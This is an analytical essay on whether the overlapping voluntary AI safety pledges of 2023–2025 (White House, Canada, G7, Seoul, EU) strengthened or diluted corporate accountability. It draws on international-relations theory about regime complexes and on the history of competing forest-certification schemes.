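# Whether overlapping voluntary AI commitments strengthened or diluted accountability

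## Which AI pledges overlapped, and what would count as accountability?

Voluntary AI commitments are public promises that companies choose to make about how they will test, secure and report on their AI systems. Between July 2023 and July 2025, governments brokered five prominent sets: one in Washington, one in Ottawa, one through the G7 group of large industrial democracies, one at a summit in Seoul and one in Brussels. The promises covered mostly the same topics and often came from the same companies.

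That repetition could strengthen or weaken accountability. If a company breaks a promise it made to three governments, all three can complain. But each can also leave the complaint to the other two, and the company can point to whichever version of the promise it kept. Determining which effect occurred requires agreement on what companies promised and what holding them to it would mean, and then a record of what they did.

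### The five instruments

The first promises were American. On 21 July 2023, as Ee and O'Brien recount in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, the Biden administration announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full list of eight is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Where it mentions particular models, it covers only frontier models, meaning roughly the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Eight more companies, among them Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple came in last, in July 2024, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

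*Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct relating to advanced generative AI* (Government of Canada, 2023) announced Canada's code on 27 September 2023. The list of signatories published with the code (Government of Canada, 2023) has 46 names, including a bank, several research institutes and Quebec's self-regulatory body for real-estate brokers. It includes none of the seven firms that had made commitments at the White House in July.

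The G7 code followed on 30 October, the date on the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023). G7 leaders (2023) welcomed it in a joint statement. Organisations "may endorse" the code, but its text, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, does not list those that have. Inflection AI endorsed it in a blog post, *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, and said the code built on the White House commitments.

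On the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the UK and South Korean governments secured promises from sixteen companies, this time including Chinese and Emirati firms. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Independent experts drafted the last of the five, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

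| Instrument | Sponsor | How companies joined | Core promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary AI Commitments (July 2023) | White House | Seven companies in July 2023, eight in September 2023, Apple in July 2024 | Test models before release, protect unreleased models from theft, label AI-made audio and images, report on capabilities and limits |
| Voluntary Code of Conduct on advanced generative AI (September 2023) | Government of Canada | Organisations sign; the list has 46 names | Assess and reduce risks, commission outside audits of public systems, publish capabilities, limits and types of training data |
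| Hiroshima Process Code of Conduct (October 2023) | G7 | Organisations may endorse it; the code has no list of signatories | Eleven actions, including testing, security, incident reporting and public reports |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (May 2024) | UK government and South Korea | Sixteen companies on a published list, with later additions | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds, and hold back any model whose risks stay above them |
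| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) | European Commission | Providers send in a signed form; 21 had signed in full by September 2026 | Document models, respect EU copyright law, manage severe risks from the most advanced models |

Nine of the sixteen companies on the first Seoul list had already joined the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All except Inflection and Meta later signed the EU code. Cohere and IBM signed all four sets of commitments, including Canada's code.

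The wording overlaps even more than the names do. One paragraph of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, lists all eight White House commitments in their original order. The list runs from red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses) to using AI to address the world's greatest challenges. The new element in Seoul was the safety framework, a company's published policy on testing its models for severe risks and on what it will do if it finds them.

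The EU code is voluntary, but unlike the other four pledges, it is tied to binding law. A firm that ignores one of the others usually breaks no law. Articles 53 and 55 of the EU's AI Act, however, place binding duties on providers of general-purpose models, and signing and following the code is one way for a provider to show that it has met them. The European Commission says in its published answers to questions about the code that the code adds no obligations of its own. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) records that in August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, found the code adequate for its purpose.

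A company that declines to sign the EU code therefore still has to meet the Act's requirements. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. A company that stays out of the Seoul commitments does not have to prove anything comparable. Good conduct under the EU code is rather weak evidence about the value of repeating pledges, because fear of the Act would explain it equally well.

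### One promise in three texts

The overlap is easiest to see in the pledges on public reporting. The sixth White House commitment has companies report publicly on "model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". Action three of the G7 code repeats this phrase, but with "advanced AI systems'" in place of "model or system". The Seoul text uses the White House phrase unchanged.

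The promises differ a good deal despite the shared phrase. At the White House, companies committed to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope. The reports should cover safety evaluations, serious limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The G7 version has a similar list, adds risks to human rights and asks organisations to keep the reports up to date, but it uses "should" throughout. The Seoul text uses the phrase without saying what a report should contain or when one is required. A separate Seoul clause on transparency about the safety commitments exempts anything that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The White House text has a narrower exception, for findings about dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to publish.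 Neither text names anyone other than the company to decide when an exception applies.

The texts also differ on which models they cover. Suppose a company releases a model that beats its own previous best but not its rivals' best. The July 2023 wording, which covers models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", probably doesn't call for a report. (If "current" means July 2023 rather than the day of release, it probably does, since the benchmark would then be GPT-4 and its contemporaries.) Wang and colleagues report that when the September companies joined, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own most advanced one. That wording does call for a report. The G7 code would too, if the release is "significant". The Seoul commitments would not, because they cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced. Under Canada's code, which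 has no such threshold, developers of any advanced generative system open to the public should publish information on its capabilities and limitations.

So a critic accusing this company of breaking a promise first has to choose which text to judge it by. This problem mostly doesn't arise for models that clearly lead the field, which are the models the promises mainly concern.

### Soft law without a hierarchy

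All five texts are soft law, meaning written standards of conduct that no court or regulator can enforce directly. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) treats softness as a matter of degree. Law is hard when its obligations are precise and legally binding and a third party has authority to apply them, and it softens as any of these weakens. The Seoul commitments contain one fairly precise promise, to publish a safety framework before the next summit in France, but it has no legal force and the text names no one to judge whether companies have kept it.

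Political scientists call a set of overlapping rules like these a regime complex. Raustiala and Victor, in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), defined it as "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". They were studying who owns seeds and plant genes, a subject affected by five separate international arrangements covering plant breeding, agriculture, crop research, trade and biodiversity. "Nonhierarchical" means that an agreement in one forum does not automatically extend to the others or override them, so when two rules conflict, nobody has settled in advance which one wins.

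Geith's *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex* applies the idea of a regime complex to AI. The fit is imperfect because Raustiala and Victor had in mind agreements and institutions that states create, whereas here companies make promises to governments. Floridi's *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* (2026) explicitly extends the term to private instruments. This seems reasonable, since the AI pledges also have no ranking among them. The Seoul text has no rule for what a company should do where its White House promise is wider or narrower. The closest it comes to a hierarchy is a request that companies align their risk thresholds with international agreements to which their home governments are party.

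### What accountability requires

Almost everyone favours accountability, and the word has become vague as a result. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens proposed a narrow meaning: a relationship between an actor and a forum, the identifiable person or body to whom the actor answers. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

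This definition excludes much of what is called accountability. Publishing information is not enough for Bovens, because transparency does not necessarily bring scrutiny by a specific forum. A model card, the document that a company publishes with a model to report its abilities, limits and safety tests, therefore falls short if nobody checks it against what the company promised. Bovens is less strict about consequences. They need only be possible, can be as informal as bad publicity, and can come from someone other than the forum, as when an ombudsman exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

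In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, Grant and Keohane (2005) define accountability as the right of some actors to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and impose sanctions if they have not. Accountability operates after the fact, though the expectation of a sanction can change behaviour beforehand. They identify seven mechanisms in world politics. Superiors can discipline subordinates, states can supervise the organisations they set up, funders can withhold money, and courts can apply the law. The other three work through markets, peers and public reputation.

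Most of the mechanisms on that list are unavailable under a voluntary AI pledge. Nobody can dismiss, defund or prosecute a company solely for breaching the Hiroshima code. The remaining pressure comes from investors and customers, other companies, and reputation. Grant and Keohane expect this where standards are not law. Their example is Nike, which activists attacked in the late 1990s over its contractors' sweatshop labour although it had not necessarily broken any law.

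The two accounts differ on who can hold someone accountable. Grant and Keohane require that the holder's authority be generally recognized, a condition that watchdogs (outside groups, journalists or researchers who check companies' conduct without official authority) may not meet, but Bovens accepts a journalist as a forum. The difference is probably smaller than it looks for AI pledges, because a company that makes a public promise to a government has set the standard itself and given at least that government a fair claim to ask about the promise.

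For practical purposes both definitions reduce to three tests.

1. **Clear standards.** An informed outsider should be able to decide, yes or no, whether a company kept its promise. The White House text does poorly here. Wang and colleagues, who set out to score companies against it, found no decidable criteria in it and had to turn the eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no indicators.
2. **Usable information.** Enough evidence has to reach outsiders, in a form that they can check. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, as the same researchers point out, companies never undertook to publish proof of what they had done. A company's silence about its security practices is therefore compatible with both a breach and full compliance.
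3. **Real consequences.** Someone who learns of a breach must be able to make it cost the company something. A fine or a lost contract would count, and so would damage to its reputation that the company has reason to fear. A critical article that it can safely ignore would not.

A company is accountable only if it meets all three tests. Nobody can prove that a company broke a vague promise, and if no one acts on a proven breach, the company suffers only embarrassment. An overlapping commitment may help on one test and hurt on another. For instance, it might make more reports public but also make it harder to establish which duty applied.

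### The case for overlap and the case against

*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) defends overlapping efforts to govern AI by comparing them to the internet, where traffic has many possible routes and can continue when one node fails. The paper argues that overlap similarly provides redundancy and resilience, and that it creates natural experiments in which some efforts succeed beyond expectations and others fail.

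Their subject is international AI governance, but the argument also applies to company pledges. If one sponsor loses interest, another still has a record of the promise. The White House pages that record the 2023 commitments are now archived and no longer updated, and the government has rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI. Wang and colleagues observe that the companies' commitments were never withdrawn along with the order. When it was rescinded, nine of those companies had already made them to the British and South Korean governments too. On this view, repeating a promise adds audiences and makes it harder for a company to dismiss the promise as a passing gesture.

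Floridi argues the opposite. He compares issuing declarations without more enforcement to printing money without more output, and says each new declaration has less power to change behaviour, just as each unit of currency buys less. He accepts that a first declaration may carry considerable weight and that a second may even reinforce it, but thinks that by the tenth or twentieth the gain has shrunk sharply, and a new text may only show that governments have failed to move beyond declarations. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) was blunter, writing that the landscape often looks like "a form of governance spectacle". Floridi also objects on ethical grounds that the appearance of protection lulls the public and relieves the pressure for real regulation.

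It is less certain how far this applies to company pledges. Most of Floridi's examples are declarations by states, and company pledges do better on the four signs he proposes for telling a useful stepping stone from an empty substitute. The signs are a sunset or review clause, a stated path to binding rules with a timeline, specific duties for identifiable actors, and some monitoring or reporting.

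The White House commitments name the companies, require public reports, and are meant to last until regulation on the same issues arrives, although they give no timeline for it. The Seoul commitments name companies and set them a deadline. The G7 code names nobody, but it has a review process and a promise of monitoring tools. Floridi would call an instrument almost certainly a substitute if it lacked all four signs, and each of these three has at least one. He says that evidence that successive declarations made binding agreements more likely would prove him wrong.

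Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* summarises a discussion that offers a middle position. Participants broadly agreed that the number of instruments is not in itself the problem, but some worried that reconciling overlapping requirements takes effort that could go into better practice. Overlap could divert effort in this way whether or not it makes anyone more accountable.

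### Compared with what?

Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because people are comparing the pledges with different things.

One comparison is between the full set of pledges and the White House commitments alone. It addresses overlap most directly, but it is also the hardest to make, because the later texts repeated old promises and added new ones at the same time. If companies published safety frameworks after Seoul, that is evidence for the value of a new promise with a deadline, but not for the value of repeating old ones. The eight commitments that Seoul repeated from the White House make a cleaner test.

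Voluntary pledges may have changed little compared with having none, because companies may have promised what they were already doing. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report on their actions six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether they did anything they would not have done anyway. Without that comparison, a high compliance score is weak evidence that pledges work and no evidence that several work better than one. If Floridi is right about false reassurance, some pledges could even leave the public worse off than having none.

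The remaining comparison is with law. The law firm Freshfields' summary, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), notes that some observers criticised the Seoul commitments for being voluntary. That criticism is fair, but it applies equally to a single pledge, so it cannot count against overlap. In July 2023 Ee and O'Brien wondered whether the new commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". The White House presented them as a first step towards binding obligations. If they were, they may have done some good even if companies kept them badly. But they could also have reduced accountability by taking the place of a statute, however closely companies followed them.

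## What does international relations theory predict when rules overlap?

International relations scholars have studied overlapping rules mostly through treaties between states, and they disagree about whether overlap helps. In *The Politics of International Regime Complexity*, Alter and Meunier introduced case studies on trade, refugees, defence, intellectual property, human rights and election monitoring, and found that overlap sometimes helped powerful states and sometimes helped weaker states and campaign groups. They argue that overlap can weaken accountability by making it harder to tell which institution is responsible for a problem, but can also strengthen it by giving more people access to the process.

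That verdict has little predictive value, but the mechanisms behind it are more useful because each depends on conditions that the AI pledges either meet or don't.

### How overlap could strengthen accountability

The best-known defence of overlap comes from climate policy. Governments had spent two decades trying to build one comprehensive system for limiting greenhouse gases, but ended up with a UN convention, development-bank funds, deals between pairs of countries, clubs such as the G20, and local schemes such as California's emissions trading. Keohane and Victor (2011) argued in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* that a loose collection like this can have advantages over any comprehensive system that governments could realistically agree on.

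Their reasoning starts from the fact that limiting emissions, compensating poorer countries, adapting to a warmer climate and developing new technology are different tasks, and governments vary widely in how much they care about each and how much they can do. A single agreement tends to move at the pace of its most reluctant members. Separate agreements let willing governments go ahead on one task and revise one rule without reopening the others. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, a lecture at the London School of Economics, Keohane (2010) used the UN's Clean Development Mechanism to show the drawbacks of a central process. The scheme gave credits for emission cuts in developing countries. Perhaps two-thirds of the credits did not represent genuine reductions, but reform was difficult because so many governments could veto it.

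Keohane thought that an ideal comprehensive regime would still be better, and he recommended regime complexes only as the best option in bad political circumstances. The advantages also come with conditions. The Harvard Project on Climate Agreements' *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, a 2010 summary of Keohane and Victor's argument, describes them as "not automatic" and warns that scattered institutions can produce chaos and gridlock. It sets out six criteria for judging a regime complex:

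- Coherence: the parts are compatible and reinforce one another.
- Accountability: others can hold actors to a set of standards and sanction those who fall short.
- Effectiveness: the rules are appropriate, and actors comply with them to a reasonable degree.
- Determinacy: people can readily find out what the rules require, and can rely on them when making costly long-term investments.
- Sustainability: only a large shock would destroy the arrangement or change it fundamentally.
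- Epistemic quality: the rules fit scientific knowledge, the people who manage them answer for them, and both the rules and the terms of accountability can change.

Keohane and Victor list accountability as a condition for success and do not argue that overlap produces it. In the summary, the climate arrangements of the time rank low on all six criteria. Anyone who cites Keohane and Victor to support having several AI pledges therefore has to show first that the pledges meet the conditions. The pledges probably do well on coherence, since they repeat each other so much, but they do badly on determinacy, judging by the trouble Wang and colleagues had with the White House text.

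Overlap also allows a few willing parties to go first. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes a trade-off between breadth and depth: an agreement can have many members or demanding rules, but rarely both. Larger negotiations also take longer. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%, while 125 parties needed 91 months to agree to a 38% cut in the round of trade talks that began in 1986. A small group can agree on stricter rules, or agree sooner, and others can join once the rules work. Trade eventually followed this path over several decades, as separate regional and sectoral treaties merged into the World Trade Organization (WTO).

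The AI pledges look a little like this, since the Seoul commitments extended the White House list to a wider group of companies and added a promise. Overlap may also help because, as Alter and Meunier point out, it brings the same few specialists together repeatedly, which builds trust and makes a good reputation more valuable. If the same company staff deal with officials in Washington, Seoul and Brussels, breaking a promise in one place could embarrass them in the others. The risk is that such groups become insular.

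Repeating a promise might also turn it into an expectation. Drezner (2007) sets out a version of this argument in *Regime Proliferation and World Politics*, drawing partly on Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's 1998 work on norms. A norm gets some of its power from the number of actors that have formally accepted it, so the social pressure on holdouts grows as more actors accept it. Alter and Meunier report a related hypothesis from Davis (2009), in *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy*. She suggests that with overlap, breaking any one agreement could do more damage to the offender's reputation, because conduct in one arena affects how people in other arenas see the offender.

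Under the argument about norms, the number of parties that accept a rule matters. By that measure, Seoul helped by bringing in new companies, but the nine that were signing for a second time added nothing. A second signature from the same company has value only under the reputational argument, and only if the second audience is watching.

Finally, overlap lets those who lose in one venue try another, which Laurence Helfer calls regime shifting. His example, as Alter and Meunier summarise it, is TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. Developing countries that wanted cheaper medicines had lost the argument at the WTO, so they turned to bodies with other priorities, such as the World Health Organization, and encouraged them to speak about balancing patents against public health. They then cited those statements at the WTO when negotiating for exceptions. The requirements of TRIPS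 did not fundamentally loosen, but developing countries secured more flexibility than American and European patent interests may have wanted.

### How overlap could weaken accountability

Drezner agrees that international rules can constrain powerful states, as long as there aren't too many rules. A single clear regime acts as a focal point, a solution everyone converges on because they expect others to. It also makes cheating visible. The Bush administration imposed steel tariffs in 2002 and removed them in 2003 after the WTO ruled against them, even though removing them hurt it politically during a re-election campaign.

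In his view, going from no rules to one regime makes outcomes depend more on rules and less on power, but past a certain point each additional regime makes power matter more again. Focal points are useful because they are rare, and every new set of rules gives governments another option they may prefer.

Overlapping rules also make breaches harder to identify. In a dispute over genetically modified food, the United States relied on WTO rules, under which the EU would have to prove scientifically that the food was unsafe. The EU relied on the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which allows precautionary restrictions. Both could claim to comply with international law, and no body had authority to rank one agreement above the other.

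When no treaty ranks above another, governments also feel less bound by them, since a government that dislikes one treaty can look for another that permits what it wants. Any state can try this, but Drezner thinks it favours strong states. They can punish others more easily than others can punish them. Antigua and Barbuda, for example, won a WTO ruling against the American ban on offshore internet gambling but had little power to enforce it. Strong states can also afford the lawyers and technical experts needed to deal with so many rules.

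Drezner cites Emilie Hafner-Burton's finding that human-rights provisions in American and European trade agreements had more effect on human rights than UN treaties did. He treats this as evidence of power, because the United States and the EU could promote the rights they preferred. But people whose treatment improved were better off with the extra agreement than with the UN treaty alone. The trade agreements presumably had more effect because a country could lose trade by breaking them, and the AI pledges have no equivalent penalty.

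Alter and Meunier distinguish two ways of exploiting overlapping rules. In forum shopping, a government picks the venue most likely to give it the decision it wants on a specific problem. Judith Kelley found governments doing this with election monitors. They encouraged friendly monitors, obstructed unfriendly ones, and used the differences between the resulting reports to justify suspect elections. In strategic inconsistency, which takes more planning, a government creates a contradictory rule in a parallel venue so that it can later choose which rule to follow. According to Alexander Betts, European states did something close to this with refugees. They created parallel venues on migration, which let them treat people fleeing persecution as economic migrants and so avoid their obligations under refugee law.

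Rivalry between sponsors can also make the rules vaguer. Britain wanted NATO to be Europe's main security institution, while France wanted the EU to have that role. Stephanie Hofmann found that their clashes left both institutions' policies vaguer than the drafters had intended.

In *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, Busch (2007) argued that countries with a trade complaint look for the precedent that will be most useful to them later, rather than simply the friendliest ruling. They can take the complaint to the WTO, take it to a regional body, or not file it at all. A WTO ruling sets a precedent for all of a country's trade relations, while a regional ruling sets one for only some of them. A country that objects to its neighbour's subsidies but has similar ones of its own might well prefer a regional ruling.

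All these accounts take overlap as given, but Benvenisti and Downs (2007) argue in *The Empire's New Clothes* that powerful states partly create it to keep their dominance and reduce their accountability at home and abroad. Single-purpose institutions make it harder for weaker states to form coalitions across issues, and unclear boundaries between them make it harder for international legal bodies to combine their rules into a coherent system. Because a fragmented system looks as though nobody designed it, powerful states also escape blame for its failures. Benvenisti and Downs were arguing against legal theorists who saw competition between institutions as a productive market.

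It is unclear how often any of this happens. Alter and Meunier note Davis's suggestion that opportunities for forum shopping may be less common than scholars imagine. Drezner found an exception in the 2001 Doha Declaration on intellectual property and public health, where links to other issues and the organisation's reputation temporarily kept great powers from moving elsewhere. He expected such barriers to weaken with time. Both sides can therefore cite the dispute over medicines, Helfer as evidence that weaker countries can gain from a second venue, and Drezner as an unusual and probably temporary case in which powerful countries did not move.

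### What decides which side is right?

Much of the disagreement among scholars arises because they study different kinds of overlap. Alter and Meunier expect overlap to have little effect where the parties broadly agree, because the parties will write matching rules or soon resolve any contradictions. Where the parties disagree, they block attempts to clarify the rules, and each keeps the interpretation it prefers. On this view, lasting ambiguity results largely from a conflict of interest, which merging the texts would not remove.

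The effect of overlapping rules also depends on whether one body defers to another. The main international standard on money laundering is a set of forty recommendations from the Financial Action Task Force, an informal group that no treaty established. Drezner describes how the Financial Stability Forum, another informal body, recommended the standard, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which is based on a treaty, then monitored whether countries followed it. The case supports his argument that great powers can easily move rule-making to a forum that suits them, but he also says that the standard achieved widespread compliance. Countries had little opportunity to play the three bodies off against each other because all three used the same recommendations.

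Without deference, conflicts between rules can last a long time. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged replacing the chemicals it was phasing out with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, so one environmental agreement worked against others. Cihon and colleagues cite this as a drawback of having no central authority, and note that governments resolved the conflict only decades later, with an amendment that takes a long time to implement.

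Overlapping rules create different risks depending on whether they conflict or repeat each other. Drezner's argument about hidden breaches assumes that rules conflict, as they did over genetically modified food. Where the AI pledges differ, the main risk is selective compliance, in which a company keeps the convenient parts and neglects the rest. Where they match, a company can't use one pledge as an excuse for breaking another, and overlap should make a breach more obvious. The main risk is then diffusion of responsibility, in which each sponsor leaves it to the others to complain.

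Overlapping rules also take more effort to navigate, and some groups can manage this better than others. Alter and Meunier expect complexity to increase the influence of experts, lawyers and campaign groups, because governments come to depend on people who understand the rules. They add, following Drezner, that this probably helps whoever can pay for the most expertise. Cihon and colleagues make a similar point about AI meetings, which are spread around the world, so small civil-society groups cannot attend them all. Repetition could reduce the effort in one respect, because a watchdog that has checked a company against one text has done most of the checking for any other text that says the same thing.

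### How have scholars applied this to AI?

Cihon and colleagues asked whether the world should have a central institution for AI. They thought that political power and efficiency favoured one, and that the slowness and brittleness of central bodies counted against it. They reached no verdict on forum shopping. In their example, campaigners frustrated with the UN talks on autonomous weapons had threatened to move to a new forum, as others had done to get a treaty banning landmines. They thought a move could speed up progress, or could lead to more forum shopping and to weak or unimplemented agreements. They also noticed that leading AI firms had representatives on the OECD's expert group but seemed to give less priority to the UN's Internet Governance Forum, and thought it plausible that such choices gave the firms some influence.

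They advised continued monitoring, and proposed asking whether the outputs of different bodies contradict each other, whether the bodies take steps to work together, and whether the whole set of institutions responds to new problems by filling gaps. These questions also work fairly well for company pledges. The five AI instruments contradict each other little, and the Seoul commitments plainly built on the Washington ones. But most of the promises cover the same ground, so less of what the later texts did was filling gaps.

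Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) were similarly cautious in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Using a Council of Europe inventory, they counted 166 AI governance initiatives by international organisations between 2015 and 2021, against 154 by national authorities, and concluded that AI governance fits the description of a regime complex. They did not assume that it would behave like other regime complexes, and made it a priority for research to find out whether actors shop for venues and whether the rules become inconsistent. They also mentioned work suggesting that private companies engage in ethics washing, committing to non-binding guidelines while circumventing regulation. If that is right, companies most want to avoid the legislature, and their preference among voluntary texts matters less.

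Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) took a firmer position in *Global AI governance*, arguing for strengthening the existing institutions rather than building a new central body. They called these institutions a weak regime complex, meaning that they have some links but mostly work separately. Like Keohane, they were choosing among imperfect options. Rivalry between the United States and China makes a powerful new institution unlikely, while separate institutions allow progress in one place when talks stall in another.

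They acknowledged that regime complexes allow actors to shirk responsibility or renege on promises, and that the four international bodies then working on AI standards had mandates that overlapped enough for companies to forum shop. Voluntary texts had also achieved little. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021, but fewer than a quarter had worked with the agency to implement the proposed policy tools, and the rest faced no repercussions.

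Roberts and colleagues suggest coordination through common targets, better information sharing, partnerships between institutions and some way to resolve conflicts. They would make creating new institutions a secondary priority because it could fragment the field further. Floridi, who later criticised repeated declarations, was one of the 2024 article's four authors. The two positions are compatible because the article defends overlapping institutions that coordinate, rather than repeated promises.

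### Does a theory about states apply to companies?

Scholars have already extended the theory beyond treaties. Abbott's *Strengthening the Transnational Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2013) applies it to climate schemes outside the inter-state system, and recommends linking them, supporting the weaker ones and encouraging new ones where there are gaps. Gasser's *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field* describes AI governance as many centres of decision-making with overlapping responsibilities and no final authority, and includes voluntary company commitments in that description. Although the theory's vocabulary is easy enough to use outside treaties, some of its mechanisms do not apply there.

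A company can sign every pledge, since joining one does not prevent it from joining another. Signing an unenforceable text also carries little risk, so a company has less reason to choose among pledges before it joins. Companies such as Cohere and IBM, which signed every pledge with a public list of signatories, choose afterwards, if they choose at all, when they decide whose wording to follow and which text to cite if someone challenges them. This seems consistent with Alter and Meunier's argument that implementation determines which agreements matter and what they mean. Companies still make some choices before joining, mainly about the EU code, which Meta did not sign and xAI signed only in part, accepting one chapter. But refusing one text is forum shopping only if the company uses another in its place.

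The four purely voluntary pledges also have no tribunal. Busch's complainants cared about precedent because a panel would rule on their case, but nobody rules on whether a company has kept its Seoul commitments. One step of regime shifting is also missing. Developing countries could bring statements from other bodies back to the WTO because, as members, they had a right to negotiate there, but an advocacy group has no such right under any of these pledges. It can only quote one pledge in public when a company defends its conduct under another. That may still have some effect, but only by embarrassing the company.

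Companies, unlike states, have governments above them. Drezner notes that American agencies often have conflicting mandates, but that administrative courts can resolve the conflicts in a way international law cannot. A legislature could go further and replace all the AI pledges with a statute. Because companies know this, the pledges have some force that their wording lacks. Companies also have a reason to sign whether or not they keep the promises, because a legislature may then feel less need to act.

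Benvenisti and Downs's argument applies in part. They thought that powerful states fragmented the rules deliberately, but AI companies did not need to arrange any overlap, because governments brokered each of the pledges, presumably for their own reasons. The effect that Benvenisti and Downs describe does not depend on motive, though, because nobody has to answer for the gaps in a set of pledges that nobody designed as a whole. Drezner's point about expertise also applies, with the large companies in the position of his powerful states. The companies have lawyers and policy staff, and they know far more than any outsider about what they did with their own models.

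Alter and Meunier expect overlap to have little effect where there is consensus. The companies agreed to every text they signed, but that is weak evidence of consensus, because agreeing to words is easy when nobody enforces them. Companies have their own reasons to red-team a model before release, so the consensus on that subject may be real. They have much less reason to welcome a duty to hold back a profitable model. If the theory is right, repeating a commitment should make little difference when companies already have reason to keep it, but should matter, for better or worse, when keeping it would cost them money.

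### What should each side expect to see?

The two sides disagree about things an outsider can observe. If overlap made no difference, companies would keep repeated promises about as well as promises they made once, and disputes would have the same outcomes no matter how many texts applied.

| Where to look | If overlap strengthens accountability | If overlap dilutes accountability |
|---|---|---|
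| Compliance | Companies keep promises that they made several times better than similar ones that they made once, including costly promises | Repeated promises fare no better, and companies keep the cheap ones and neglect the costly ones |
| Public disputes | Critics cite several texts together, and the company corrects its conduct or explains it | The dispute turns into an argument about which text applies, and the company cites the one that it kept |
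| Company choices | Companies join demanding instruments as well as lenient ones, and follow the stricter wording where texts differ | Companies avoid the demanding instrument and point to a lenient one, or adopt the narrowest reading |
| Later pledges | Each new text is more precise than the last and says how it relates to earlier ones | New texts repeat old promises in wording that is equally vague or vaguer |
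| Follow-up by sponsors | When one government loses interest, another asks companies what they have done | Each government leaves the question to the others, and nobody asks |
| Law | Legislators turn repeated promises into binding duties | Companies or officials cite the pledges as a reason not to legislate |

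## What happened when voluntary codes overlapped in other fields?

The AI pledges are only a few years old, but timber companies, chemical makers and cities have been making voluntary promises for much longer. The forest industry is the closest parallel, because rival schemes there had similar requirements and competed for some of the same companies.

### Rival labels for timber

Governments failed to agree on a binding forest convention at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992. A year later, environmental groups, businesses and foundations launched the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies well-managed forests and lets products made from their wood carry a label. *Assembling an Experimentalist Regime* (Overdevest and Zeitlin, 2012) describes the FSC's design. Three chambers with equal votes, representing environmental, economic and social interests, set the standards. Accredited outside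 auditors assess each forest every five years, carry out smaller checks every year, and publish summaries of their findings.

The industry soon set up its own schemes. The American Forest and Paper Association created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, which gave companies more flexibility. Landowners' associations in Finland, Sweden and Germany started another, now called the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), partly because small owners who don't harvest every year thought annual audits too expensive. The PEFC later took in many national industry schemes, including the American one. At first these rivals lacked independent audits, regular revision of their rules and any formal role for outside groups. Even so, by April 2011 the PEFC had certified 60% more land than the FSC.

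This could have become a race to the bottom, and campaigners treated it as one. Fischer and Lyon (2014), in *Competing Environmental Labels*, quote a full-page newspaper advertisement from 2005 in which a group of NGOs asked of the American industry scheme, "Isn't that like the fox guarding the henhouse?" The NGOs also published point-by-point comparisons showing where the industry schemes were weaker, hoping that buyers would reject them.

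According to Overdevest and Zeitlin, retailers, government purchasing agencies and the World Bank began comparing the schemes too. Retailers had reputations to protect, since NGOs had already campaigned against some of them over the wood they sold. The industry schemes needed these buyers' approval, so they added independent audits, consultation with outsiders, regular revisions and standards based on performance. The FSC introduced simpler procedures and group certificates for small forests after the comparisons showed that its rivals were cheaper and easier to join.

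So the weaker standards became stricter, at least on paper. A 2011 study by the conservation group WWF found that the PEFC's latest revision had brought it "much closer" to a code of good practice that the FSC endorsed. Other researchers pointed to remaining gaps in the substantive rules, such as those on clear-cutting and logging near rivers. Overdevest and Zeitlin reply that a stricter rule isn't always better for a particular forest. That is fair, but it also means that tightening a rule hasn't necessarily helped a forest. They acknowledge that the comparisons mostly covered written standards and neglected what happened in the forests.

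Legislation came later. In 2008 the United States extended the Lacey Act, an old wildlife law, to make it a crime to trade in timber harvested illegally abroad. Penalties depend partly on whether the trader took "due care". The EU's 2010 Timber Regulation required every business placing timber on the European market to show "due diligence". A business could do this by using an export licence from a country that had a timber agreement with the EU, running its own risk management system, or joining a monitoring scheme that the European Commission recognised.

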